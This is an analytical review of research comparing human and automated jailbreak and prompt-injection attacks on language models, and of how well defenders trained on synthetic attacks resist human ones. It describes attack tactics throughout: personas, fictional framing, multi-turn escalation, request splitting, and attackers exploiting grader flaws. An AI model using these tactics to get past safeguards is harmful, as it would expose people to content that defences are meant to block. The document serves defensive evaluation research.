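GPT-Red's predecessors and experimental versions also found tricks that mainly exploited the tests. One test told the defender not to use symbols or pictograms, and its automatic grader counted Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. Another attack asked for a data structure with at least 50 nested levels, so that the defender would lose count of the brackets and break a rule about valid formatting. These attacks earn rewards and show how an attacker's strategy can drift towards its grader's weaknesses, but they are little help in understanding how people obtain harmful content.

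The one GPT-Red jailbreak that Wallace and colleagues print in detail combines several familiar tactics. It gives the defender an advisory role, sets the request in fiction and lists safety rules that the request appears to follow. This is much closer to an elaborate forum jailbreak than most of Self-RedTeam's examples are. A single chosen example can't show how often GPT-Red writes this way, and Wallace and colleagues don't report what share of its jailbreaks use each tactic.

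Attackers trained against a single defender often narrowed to one class of attack. Training against many defenders with different strengths reduced this narrowing. In one experiment, an early attacker trained against nine frozen models, and an attack that worked on one often failed on others. This suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. The variety of defenders may therefore matter as much as whether each one adapts. However, the resulting attacks are still tailored to models and don't represent what people try.

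### GPT-Red, human red-teamers and the defenders

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attacks from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. They removed each human attack from its scenario and had a model write a replacement, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the defender, it did about as well as the humans on average. It did better with practice attempts, and GPT-Red had the highest average attack success rate.

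This comparison measures the strength of attacks other than jailbreaks, and it doesn't show whether the human and machine attacks used similar tactics. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. The competition supplied the scenarios, so the test hardly measured that kind of invention.

The effect on defenders was large, at least for prompt injection. In a controlled experiment with smaller models, a defender trained in self-play became more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could revise its attacks after testing them. OpenAI then added the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training and kept the stronger half for testing. On these stronger attacks, and on types of task it had not seen in this training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

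GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. After correcting one grading error, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human prompt injections from the competition. But the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to human attackers who can adapt.

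The biggest reported improvement was on attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of them, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the gain. A GPT-Red-style attacker had also specialised in this kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, so its success with prompt injection may not extend to them.

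### Attacks over several turns

GPT-Red trains on some multi-turn jailbreaks. It may steer an ordinary conversation over several messages before making the harmful request, for example by moving from software debugging to help with malware. People escalate in the same general way, but it remains unknown whether GPT-Red takes similar steps, changes course at similar points or responds to a refusal as a person would.

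A long search can end in a short conversation. In tests where GPT-Red submits one final message, the defender's conversation includes none of the failed attempts that led to it. In one test, GPT-Red wrote a script that tried several versions of the same message five times each, then submitted one that had worked every time. In another, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities. A person could follow either plan, but few would have the patience to do it by hand.

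Other attackers work from a plan. Liu and colleagues tested their defenders with X-Teaming, which uses GPT-4o to plan a conversation and a Qwen model to carry it out. It breaks a harmful request into questions that look harmless and steers the defender towards the goal, revising its prompts as it goes. The test used 50 requests, with ten plans for each and three turns per conversation. The table compares the results with those for PAIR, which revises a single prompt.

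| Defender | X-Teaming ASR, before and after | PAIR ASR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% |

Self-play on single prompts gave some protection against multi-turn attacks, but X-Teaming still succeeded on most requests. The drop for Qwen2.5-7B is only four requests out of 50, so much of it could be due to chance. The columns are also hard to compare because different judges scored the two attacks.

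Counting a request as broken when any of the ten plans works can understate the defender's improvement. If the plans succeed independently at the same rate, an ASR of 88% corresponds to a success rate of about 19% per plan, and an ASR of 80% to about 15%. The defender is then about 22% less likely to fail on each plan, although its ASR fell by only 9% in relative terms. PAIR also makes several attempts, so a similar correction would increase its reductions too.

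X-Teaming's plans use two human tactics, splitting and gradual escalation, but they are more regular than most human conversations. A person doesn't usually prepare ten plans or decide in advance to finish in three turns, and may abandon the original idea after an unexpected reply. Liu and colleagues used X-Teaming only to measure robustness, so their results don't show how closely its plans match human ones.

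GOAT, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, lets its attacker model decide more during the conversation. The model receives descriptions of several known tactics, including personas and hypothetical framing. After each reply, it reasons about what happened and chooses what to try next. This is closer to how a person might adapt, but people supplied the tactics. GOAT can therefore show that a model can use human tactics in conversation, but not that it would discover them through co-training.

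Comparing the overall mix of tactics wouldn't settle whether such plans are human-like, because two attackers can use the same tactics equally often but in a different order. One might begin with a story and add a persona only after a refusal, while another might start with the persona and then abandon it for a story. Researchers would need to label every turn and compare how often one tactic follows another, separately for cases where the defender refuses, partly complies or fully complies. They would also need to give human and machine attackers the same requests and the same defender, since the defender's replies affect what attackers try next.

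### Human conversations in a single message

Human multi-turn attacks could succeed because the gradual exchange makes the defender more likely to comply, or because the person learns along the way which wording works. Compressing a finished conversation into one message helps separate these explanations. If the compressed version still works, the gradual exchange wasn't needed to make the defender comply.

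M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), published in 2025, uses templates to combine the messages a person wrote into one prompt, formatted as a list, a numbered sequence or a piece of code. On the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks collection, these single prompts often worked as well as the original conversations or better. Many of the attacks therefore didn't need separate turns once someone had worked out what to ask.

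However, the templates also reformat the request as a list or code, and changing the format is itself a jailbreak tactic. The new format could make up for the effectiveness a compressed prompt loses when the turns are removed. A fair test would put ordinary one-message requests into the same templates to measure how much the format contributes.

The original conversations are also at a disadvantage when researchers replay them against a new model. The person wrote each message in response to another model's replies, so a later message may refer to something the new model never said. A live attacker would adjust to the new model's replies, so a co-trained attacker that outperforms the replays wouldn't necessarily outperform a person in conversation.

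Compression also keeps what the person learned from the exchange, such as which parts of the request to separate and which wording to avoid. A single-turn attacker could in principle write the same final prompt, but it would have to discover those choices another way, as GPT-Red can through practice attempts. The Self-RedTeam attacker gets one try per round and learns only through changes to its weights, so it can't plan around a particular refusal.

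## Human and machine attackers tested on the same defences

Testing how strong human and machine attacks are requires separate tests from measuring how closely they resemble each other. Ideally, people and machines would try to get the same harmful requests past the same defences. Researchers rarely run such tests on a large scale because skilled people are expensive, and the tests they do run tend to favour one side.

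*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), an early example, introduced PAIR and compared it with the ten most successful jailbreak templates that people had shared on a website. Using only the top ten favoured the human side, and the paper concedes that the comparison is not necessarily fair. PAIR also had an advantage, because it could revise its prompt after a refusal while the templates stayed the same.

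### Red-teamers against six automated attacks

A fairer test needs people who can react to the defender. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three frontier language models before release. The red-teamers attacked four defences using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

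All four defences are built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR (representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers) disrupts the model's internal activity when the content turns harmful. CYGNET, which is closed-source, uses a similar mechanism. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to behave safely while an optimiser disturbs its internal activity. DeRTa trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply.

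A human red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request and could use only a chat interface. If the attempt partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another person tried again, so up to three people could work on one request. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings. They calculated an ensemble rate, in which a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

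| Attacker | RR | LAT | DeRTa | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0.0%* |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0.0%* |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0.0%* |
| Zero-shot prompts from a model | 1.7% | 3.8% | 16.2% | – |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.2% | – |
| AutoDAN | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 0.0%* |

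*From the CYGNET developers' own paper; Li and colleagues did not rerun these attacks.

People beat the ensemble by 19.6 percentage points on DeRTa, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT. Their successful attacks averaged between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence, and 91.62% needed more than one turn. Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. They removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity because of sensitive content, so the dataset underrepresents those subjects.

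The red-teamers labelled each success with one main tactic from a list of seven. Obfuscation, a series of innocent-looking questions, and directly asking for the harmful content each worked on every defence. In a survey afterwards, the red-teamers said they changed their approach to suit each model. Several found fictional framing less effective than usual. Against RR, which produced gibberish once certain words came up, they first agreed substitute words with the model. A game of opposites worked well on DeRTa and CYGNET, but one red-teamer who had relied on it found LAT almost immune.

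Li and colleagues also tested RMU, a method that tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. On 43 questions, human red-teamers recovered the knowledge 25.6 points more often than the ensemble did. This time the red-teamers could choose their questions, had no limit per question, and spent 240 hours in total.

### Why the human lead was so large

All six automated attacks had to work in one message, while people could hold a conversation. About 8% of the human successes used a single turn, or roughly 6% of all 960 combinations of request and defence. The 6% figure may understate how often people would succeed if they had only one message, because in this test they had no reason to stop at one. The M2S experiments suggest that many of these conversations would still have worked as a single prompt.

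The machine attackers were also well below full strength, since their default settings were not adapted to the defence under attack. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that an attacker trained with reinforcement learning had reached a 100% ASR against RR on HarmBench. For each request, it had 32 sessions of five tries, and it saw the defender's reply and a score after each try. Training updated its weights between sessions. It had also received the method section of the paper that introduced the defence.

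People broke RR on about half the requests. Six standard automated attacks together broke it on a twelfth, and an attack adapted to the defence broke it on all of them. The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because the adapted attack used token probabilities that a chat user can't see. Even so, it suggests that much of the human lead on RR came from which automated attacks were chosen for the comparison.

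People could also carry discoveries from one request to the next, whereas PAIR starts afresh each time. One red-teamer reported finding a style of input that worked especially well on CYGNET and using it in many submissions. The 30-minute limit therefore understates the work behind later human attacks, because they drew on what the red-teamer had already learned about that defence.

Li and colleagues checked human and automated successes differently, which probably put the human attackers at a disadvantage. For automated attacks, GPT-4o judged the replies first, and a person then checked the ones it flagged. This seems to have missed few real successes, since a human check of 100 replies that GPT-4o had judged harmless found none that were harmful. For human attacks, people judged first, and GPT-4o could then reject the jailbreaks they had approved. It rejected 11.6% of those on RR, where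 the human ASR would otherwise have been about 58%.

The two sides' budgets are harder to compare. The original GCG makes 256,000 queries per request, far more than anyone could type in half an hour. But Li and colleagues point out that people cost orders of magnitude more money. With equal spending, the automated attacks could have run much longer or restarted many times. Neither budget matches that of a malicious user, who may care about a single request and spend days on it. Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

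Li and colleagues conclude that robustness to automated attacks poorly predicts robustness to human attackers. Their main example is CYGNET, which withstood every automated attack in its developers' tests, but which human attackers broke more often than they broke RR (70.4% against 51.7%). This reversal depends on the developers' results, which Li and colleagues didn't rerun and which may have used a different system prompt. The three defences that they tested themselves with both kinds of attack ranked in the same order under each.

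The sizes of the differences still support their conclusion. The ensemble broke LAT on 24 requests and RR on 20, so a developer who had only those results would consider the two defences about equally safe. People broke LAT on 181 requests and RR on 124.

### A crowd against an adaptive search

Nasr and colleagues also compared people with a much stronger machine attack. More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes by writing prompt injections against AI agents doing tasks such as handling email. The contest had 40 challenges with various models and defences. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but at least one person succeeded at each challenge.

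The machine attack was an evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts in batches of eight, using the agent's replies and scores from another model as feedback. The program kept a varied pool of the best attempts, and the search could make up to 800 queries for each scenario. The search and the human participants faced the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
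|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search attack, one run per scenario | 69% |

Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them. The best participant beat the search by about two scenarios, which could easily be due to chance. These results support the claim that a large group of people can find attacks that one automated search misses, but they don't show that a typical person is a stronger attacker than the search.

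One success is enough to break a scenario, so a crowd benefits from having more people, and an attack benefits from having more tries. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues say its results varied a lot between runs. It failed on nine scenarios. If a new run had a 30% chance of breaking each of these, ten more runs would leave an average of only 0.25 scenarios unbroken. The fairest comparison would be between a crowd and many independent searches, ideally using different methods.

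Nasr and colleagues discuss two other reasons why such rates are hard to compare. Human skill varies so widely that an average is misleading, especially in an open contest where beginners or people resubmitting the same text may account for most of the attempts. Each attempt also takes a person much longer than a program, so a program may need many more attempts and still finish sooner.

The contest's success rates depend heavily on the unit of counting. People succeeded in 100% of scenarios, but only 0.4% of their submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions. For GPT-5 with another defence, the rate per submission was 0.0%, even though participants reportedly beat every challenge. The successes may have been too few to show after rounding. The contest also scored participants more strictly than the search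 was scored, because the agent had to complete the user's original task as well as the attacker's.

Rates per submission can even make a defence look harmful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard, which tries to filter out attacks. This difference more likely arose because different people made the attempts, or because they had already learned what worked, than because the filter helped them. The prizes also rewarded shorter successful prompts, so participants who had broken a scenario had a reason to keep submitting variations that worked.

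The machines' tactics were mostly familiar. The search used encodings, foreign languages and fake system messages, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy at a glance. In a separate jailbreak experiment, their reinforcement-learning attacker used a spy-thriller framing, which was also familiar. This result shows that people don't have to write each fictional frame by hand. It doesn't show that the attacker invented the tactic, because the attacker started from a model without safety training, and that model's training data may well have described such prompts.

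### Human testing in 2026

Researchers still pay people to attack new defences. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours on attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model, either as text or as an image. That is about one submission every three minutes and about $52 per successful strategy.

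The paper also pools attacks found by people and by two automated methods, and replays them against six models on the same 45 combinations of user task and malicious goal. Using the same combinations avoids some of the counting problems in the earlier contest, but people attempted only 42 of them and the other three count as human failures, so human attacks can score at most 93%. Replaying attacks also removes the chance to adapt them to each model.

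At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red's attacks stronger than the human attacks from an earlier contest, but say this doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers.

### People who use programs

In practice many attackers combine their own ideas with automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking AI systems. The data cover 30 challenges over the 400 days to March 2025. Most challenges involve getting a model to reveal a hidden string or misuse a tool, so they test a wider set of skills than jailbreaking.

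Users could type into a chat window or send messages with a program. Mulla and colleagues used rules, a trained classifier and language models to work out which method users had chosen. They then counted each pair of user and challenge once, as solved or unsolved, however many messages the user had sent.

| Approach to a challenge | Share of pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
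| – automation only (160 pairs) | 76.9% |
| – automation and manual work (187 pairs) | 63.1% |

Individual messages succeeded 1.97% of the time, so most solutions came after many failures. Automation appeared in 5.2% of the pairs. This figure fits the number of pairs, though Mulla and colleagues describe it as a share of users in some places and a share of attacks in others.

Users chose their own methods and challenges, so giving everyone a script wouldn't necessarily raise their success rate by the 22-point advantage seen for automation. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, and more reason when manual work keeps failing. If so, people would use automation more often on hard challenges, which would make it look less effective than it is.

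Judging roughly from their results for each challenge, the choice of challenges explains very little of the overall gap. If manual users had kept their success rate on each challenge but spread their attempts over the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as their actual rate. The two challenges with the highest rates of automation had few manual users, none of whom succeeded. Without those two, the success rates are about 54% for manual users and 72% for automated users.

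Differences between the users may explain much of the remaining difference. People who write programs to attack a model probably know more about the field and are more determined. The classification method also creates some of the difference. Sessions are initially labelled manual if they have ten messages or fewer and automated if they have over 1,000, so a person who gives up after three messages counts as a manual failure. A fairer test would randomly assign users of similar skill to work with or without automation and give them equal time.

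Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. This difference is also partly a selection effect, because people often solve easy challenges before anyone would start writing a program. In one example, a user got a hidden string on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a riddle. In another, a program kept varying a database query and succeeded on attempt 614. A person could have come up with the query but would probably have given up long before then.

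More than half of the automated pairs also included manual work. These users might find a promising idea by hand and have a program test variations of it, or look at the program's results and change direction. The resulting prompts can combine a program's wording with a person's strategy. Li and colleagues' red-teamers also mixed the two. One had another chatbot write a fake scholarly article and used it to get CYGNET to treat harmful material as harmless.

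Human red-teamers can hand over even more of the work with a method called jailbreaking-to-jailbreak. They first jailbreak a capable model so that it will help with attacks, and that model then attacks other models automatically. On HarmBench's standard requests, this method succeeded against GPT-4o more often than leading automated attacks did. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) cite this work for the claim that the best attacker models perform on par with experienced human red-teamers. Because a person jailbreaks the attacker model beforehand, the comparison partly credits the machine with that person's skill.

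### When the attacker is more capable than the defender

Panfilov and colleagues studied how an attacker's success depends on its general ability. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and defender with PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. To keep refusals from affecting the results, they first fine-tuned the attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed most of their reluctance to help. They used 50 HarmBench requests and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

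As a measure of capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. For each defender, Panfilov and colleagues related ASR to the gap between its score and the attacker's, using the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(ASR) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(defender's score)] + b

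The median fit across most defenders has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which gives an ASR of about 31% when attacker and defender have equal scores. Panfilov and colleagues then use the formula to forecast human success, treating a human red-teamer as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. The forecast ASR is about 64% against a defender that scores 80% and about 11% against one that scores 95%.

No people took part in these experiments, so the forecast assumes that human attackers follow the same curve as models. There are reasons to doubt this. An exam score doesn't measure how well someone can disguise a request or notice a weakness in a reply. Among the attacker models, success correlated more closely with scores in social-science subjects than with those in science and engineering, which Panfilov and colleagues think may reflect skill at persuasion. They also acknowledge that people learn over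 time and can apply a trick they found on one request to others.

Safety training can also move a defender well away from the curve. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores would predict. One was Llama-3-8B, and Li and colleagues' defences came from the same family. People still broke those defences on at least half the requests, despite their extra protection. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama-3-8B's extra robustness came from training against automated attacks. If so, it may have given less protection against people who could hold a conversation.

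The forecast also depends on human capability staying fixed, which is true only of people working alone. An attacker who uses a newer model to write prompts gains some of that model's ability. Panfilov and colleagues warn that stronger open models put existing systems at risk. A defender could therefore become almost impossible to jailbreak by hand but remain vulnerable to a person with a good attacker model.

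People may still contribute tactics that machines don't find. Panfilov and colleagues write that multi-turn attacks, past-tense questions about harmful acts, and requests split into pieces do not "emerge naturally from automated pipelines". They didn't test this claim, which they make while reviewing earlier work. They also say that people often miss the strange but effective inputs that gradient-based searches find. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly describe manual red-teaming as still critical for finding new kinds of attack.

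The claim about emergence depends heavily on what the pipeline allows. A system that accepts only one message can't discover a multi-turn attack, however capable its attacker is. Crescendo uses several turns, and Panfilov and colleagues note that it also uses the past tense, but people designed it to escalate this way. Many other attacker models, like GOAT, receive human-written examples of tactics in their instructions, so their attacks can't show what a machine would find unaided.

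Tava's co-training runs come closer to testing this, because the attacker moved towards fictional framing even though its instructions described no tactics. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out at least one common human tactic, but the model had probably seen fictional jailbreaks in its original training data. A similar experiment with several turns per attack could show whether gradual escalation and splitting also appear, or whether people have to supply them.

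## Whether defenders trained on synthetic attacks resist human ones

To test transfer directly, researchers have to train a defender on machine-written attacks and then attack it with human ones. Liu and colleagues did this with the Self-RedTeam defenders, though they weren't trying to compare human and synthetic prompts. Of the many test sets they report, two differ fairly clearly in whether humans or machines wrote the prompts.

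The human set consists of DAN prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), the research institute Ai2's report on training a family of open models, builds such a set by inserting harmful requests from HarmBench into the jailbreak templates collected for *Do Anything Now*, then sampling 300 of the results. Liu and colleagues ran Ai2's test suite, so they probably used the same 300 prompts. People wrote the templates, but nobody adapted them to the defender under test. The synthetic set consists of the machine-written WildJailbreak prompts that Liu and colleagues held back from training.

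Co-training reduced attack success on both DAN and WildJailbreak. On DAN, the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 21.7% to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 54.0% to 23.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. On WildJailbreak, it fell from 74.2% to 37.2% for Qwen and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama. Human persona prompts became less than half as effective, even though these defenders were trained only on plain requests and their own attacker's rewrites, which almost never used a persona.

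### Co-training compared with plain requests

Half the requests in Self-RedTeam's training reach the defender unaltered, and practice on those might be enough to produce the improvement on DAN without the attacks. Liu and colleagues trained another set of defenders on only the unaltered requests, using the same reinforcement learning and judge.

The table compares the two kinds of training. Both also include supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of helpful replies to ordinary requests, which Liu and colleagues add because the defenders otherwise become worse at conversation. Each figure is the share of prompts that succeeded.

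| Starting model | DAN: before | DAN: plain requests | DAN: co-training | WildJailbreak: before | WildJailbreak: plain requests | WildJailbreak: co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
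| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

For the four ordinary models, co-training with an attacker gave better results than training on plain requests on the synthetic WildJailbreak prompts, but not on the human DAN prompts. Co-training was ahead by 4.5 to 13.3 percentage points on WildJailbreak, while training on plain requests was ahead each time on DAN, by no more than one point.

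Liu and colleagues report that co-training made Qwen2.5-14B 17.33% safer than training on plain requests did. They don't compare results on human and synthetic prompts, and the 17.33% figure doesn't show the difference because it is an average over several benchmarks.

Training on plain harmful requests may work so well against DAN prompts because the template surrounds the request with a persona but leaves the request itself in plain words. A defender that has learned to recognise the request can refuse it, whatever character it has been told to play. WildJailbreak prompts often disguise the request itself, so training on reworded requests should help more against them.

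The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to human authorship. Self-RedTeam's training requests come from WildJailbreak, so its attacker's rewrites share subjects with the WildJailbreak test, and a language model wrote both. The DAN prompts use other requests and a different tactic. A cleaner experiment would have people and a model each write prompts from the same requests and the same list of tactics.

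### When the gain does reach human prompts

The result depends on the supervised fine-tuning. Without it, co-training did much better than plain requests on DAN for all three Qwen models.

| Starting model, no helpful-reply examples | DAN: plain requests | DAN: co-training | WildJailbreak: plain requests | WildJailbreak: co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.6% | 12.7% | 68.1% | 51.0% |
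| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 5.8% | 59.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.2% | 4.0% | 51.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 24.6% | 34.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 54.2% | 53.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% |

Training against synthetic attacks can add protection against human ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, co-training stopped two-thirds of the DAN attacks that still succeeded after training on plain requests, a larger proportional reduction than on WildJailbreak.

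Worse instruction following can't explain the difference in resistance to personas. It would make a defender resist them, since a persona is an elaborate instruction, but both kinds of training reduced instruction following by about the same amount. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 80.4% to 68.5% with plain requests and to 69.1% with co-training.

Adding the helpful replies then erased the advantage. On DAN, the co-trained Qwen2.5-7B went from 5.8% back up to 22.2%, and the 14B model from 4.0% to 10.6%. This may be because examples of helpfulness make a model more willing to accept whatever role the user proposes, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Few developers would ship the version without these examples. In ordinary conversation, the co-trained 14B model beat GPT-4o 21.0% of the time without them and 38.1% with them.

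Co-training had mixed results for the Llama models. When trained without the helpful replies, ordinary Llama did worse on DAN after co-training than after training on plain requests. With the helpful replies included, the version that had its refusals removed did 5.6 points better after co-training. But the co-trained version also refused 19.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 10.6% for its plain-request counterpart, so part of its lead may come from refusing anything suspicious more often.

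The format of the defender's replies also has a large effect. When Liu and colleagues dropped the private reasoning step and the helpful replies, co-trained Qwen2.5-14B had a DAN rate of 8.2% and still won 37.7% of the conversation comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B's rate was 16.8%, about half that of either version in the first table. No defender was trained on plain requests without reasoning, so the effect of the attacks here is unknown. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered the DAN rate to 14.0%, but the model answered only about half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

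### How much of this could be chance

A difference of 0.8 points on 300 prompts amounts to two or three prompts. If the prompts were independent, a rate of 22% would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the uncertainty is probably larger because many prompts share a template. The small leads for plain requests on DAN are therefore not evidence of a real difference by themselves.

That noise could also hide a real advantage for co-training. Across the four ordinary models, co-training lowered the WildJailbreak rate by an average of 19% relative to plain requests. Because rates on DAN are lower, the same proportional gain there would be only about 4 points, which would be hard to detect in any one model. None of the four showed a gain close to that size, so an equal gain is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

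Variation between training runs adds to the problem. Liu and colleagues report some results twice, in different tables. On DAN, Llama-3.1-8B scores 23.9% in one table and 21.3% in the other after co-training with helpful replies, and 24.6% and 19.0% after co-training without them. The 19.0% is slightly better than the 19.7% for plain requests, so the apparent harm from co-training in that model may be due to chance in one set of runs.

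The WildJailbreak result is more secure because co-training was ahead for all five starting models, with and without the helpful replies. Individual gaps are still uncertain, because eight checkpoints of the Llama model with refusals removed varied by about 8 points around their average of 24.0%. The smallest gap in the first table, 4.5 points for ordinary Llama, could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also tested models on the HarmBench adversarial set, but the overall failure rate is almost useless for judging resistance to human attacks. The set contains 1,500 ready-made attacks, 100 from each of 15 methods, and only one of the methods is human jailbreaks. The rest include GCG, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN. After co-training, Qwen2.5-14B failed on 6.4% of the set, or 96 attacks. In principle, all 96 could have been human jailbreaks, though the actual failures are surely more spread out.

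### A second look at the same defenders

Paulus and colleagues retested Self-RedTeam alongside their own system, AdvGame. They used the Qwen2.5-7B defender that Liu and colleagues had released and trained a Llama-3.1-8B defender with the published code. Ai2's suite normally checks whether the model refused, but they had GPT-4o judge whether the reply was harmful.

| Test, share of prompts that succeeded | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
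|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| HarmBench adversarial | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildGuardTest adversarial | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |

The retest confirmed most of the original results for the Qwen defender. Its relative improvement on WildJailbreak was 41%, compared with 43% in Liu and colleagues' tests, and the results on the other two mainly synthetic sets were also close. But Paulus and colleagues found no improvement on DAN, where Liu and colleagues had found 43%. The Llama defender improved on DAN by about a third, but its success rate on WildJailbreak fell by 80%.

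The change of judge may explain the missing improvement. Some DAN templates tell the model to answer twice, once as itself and once as the unrestricted character. If the model refuses as itself but complies as the character, the reply could count as a refusal under one judge's rule and as harmful under the other's. Liu and colleagues also had the defender reason before answering, and cut each answer to 512 tokens before passing it to the classifier. Paulus and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, and someone would need to read the replies to settle it. Until then, it is uncertain how much Self-RedTeam protects against human personas, at least for Qwen.

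### AdvGame's uneven protection

AdvGame independently tests the same question, but the results for its two defenders conflict. Both became very resistant to WildJailbreak, with attack success rates falling by nearly 90%. On DAN, the Qwen defender improved by 72% and the Llama defender by only 15%. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that DAN is the only benchmark on which their Llama defender does worse than the other defences they compared it with.

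The Llama result is the clearest example of a defender that looks safe on synthetic jailbreaks but remains exposed to old human ones. A lack of instructions to imitate people can't explain it, because AdvGame's attacker is told to write a prompt "that a malicious user might write in the wild", though it gets no separate reward for doing so. The two attacks that Paulus and colleagues print, both from the Qwen attacker, are polite requests from someone who claims to be doing research. A forum user might write such requests too, but they are very different from a DAN prompt.

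The contrast between the sets is partly due to how Paulus and colleagues developed the system. They trained on WildJailbreak's plain requests and checked progress on 512 of its adversarial prompts, half harmful and half benign. Any choices they based on those checks would favour WildJailbreak over DAN.

Llama can learn to resist the DAN prompts under another training method. In AdvGame-GRPO, a version of AdvGame in which the judge scores each reply separately instead of choosing between two, the Llama defender's DAN rate fell to 0.3%. But the defender also complied with only 45.6% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, down from 98.8% before training. A defender can resist human jailbreaks by refusing everything that resembles one, so a low DAN rate should be read alongside the rate of needless refusals.

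Paulus and colleagues also tested how much the attacker's training contributes. In one version of the Qwen experiment, the attacker learned to write in the required format but not to succeed more often. The table compares this change with two others, each made separately.

| Qwen2.5-7B defender | DAN | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to succeed | 15.0% | 16.6% |
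| Judge scores replies one at a time | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| Current model writes the training text, without averaging | 25.0% | 49.5% |

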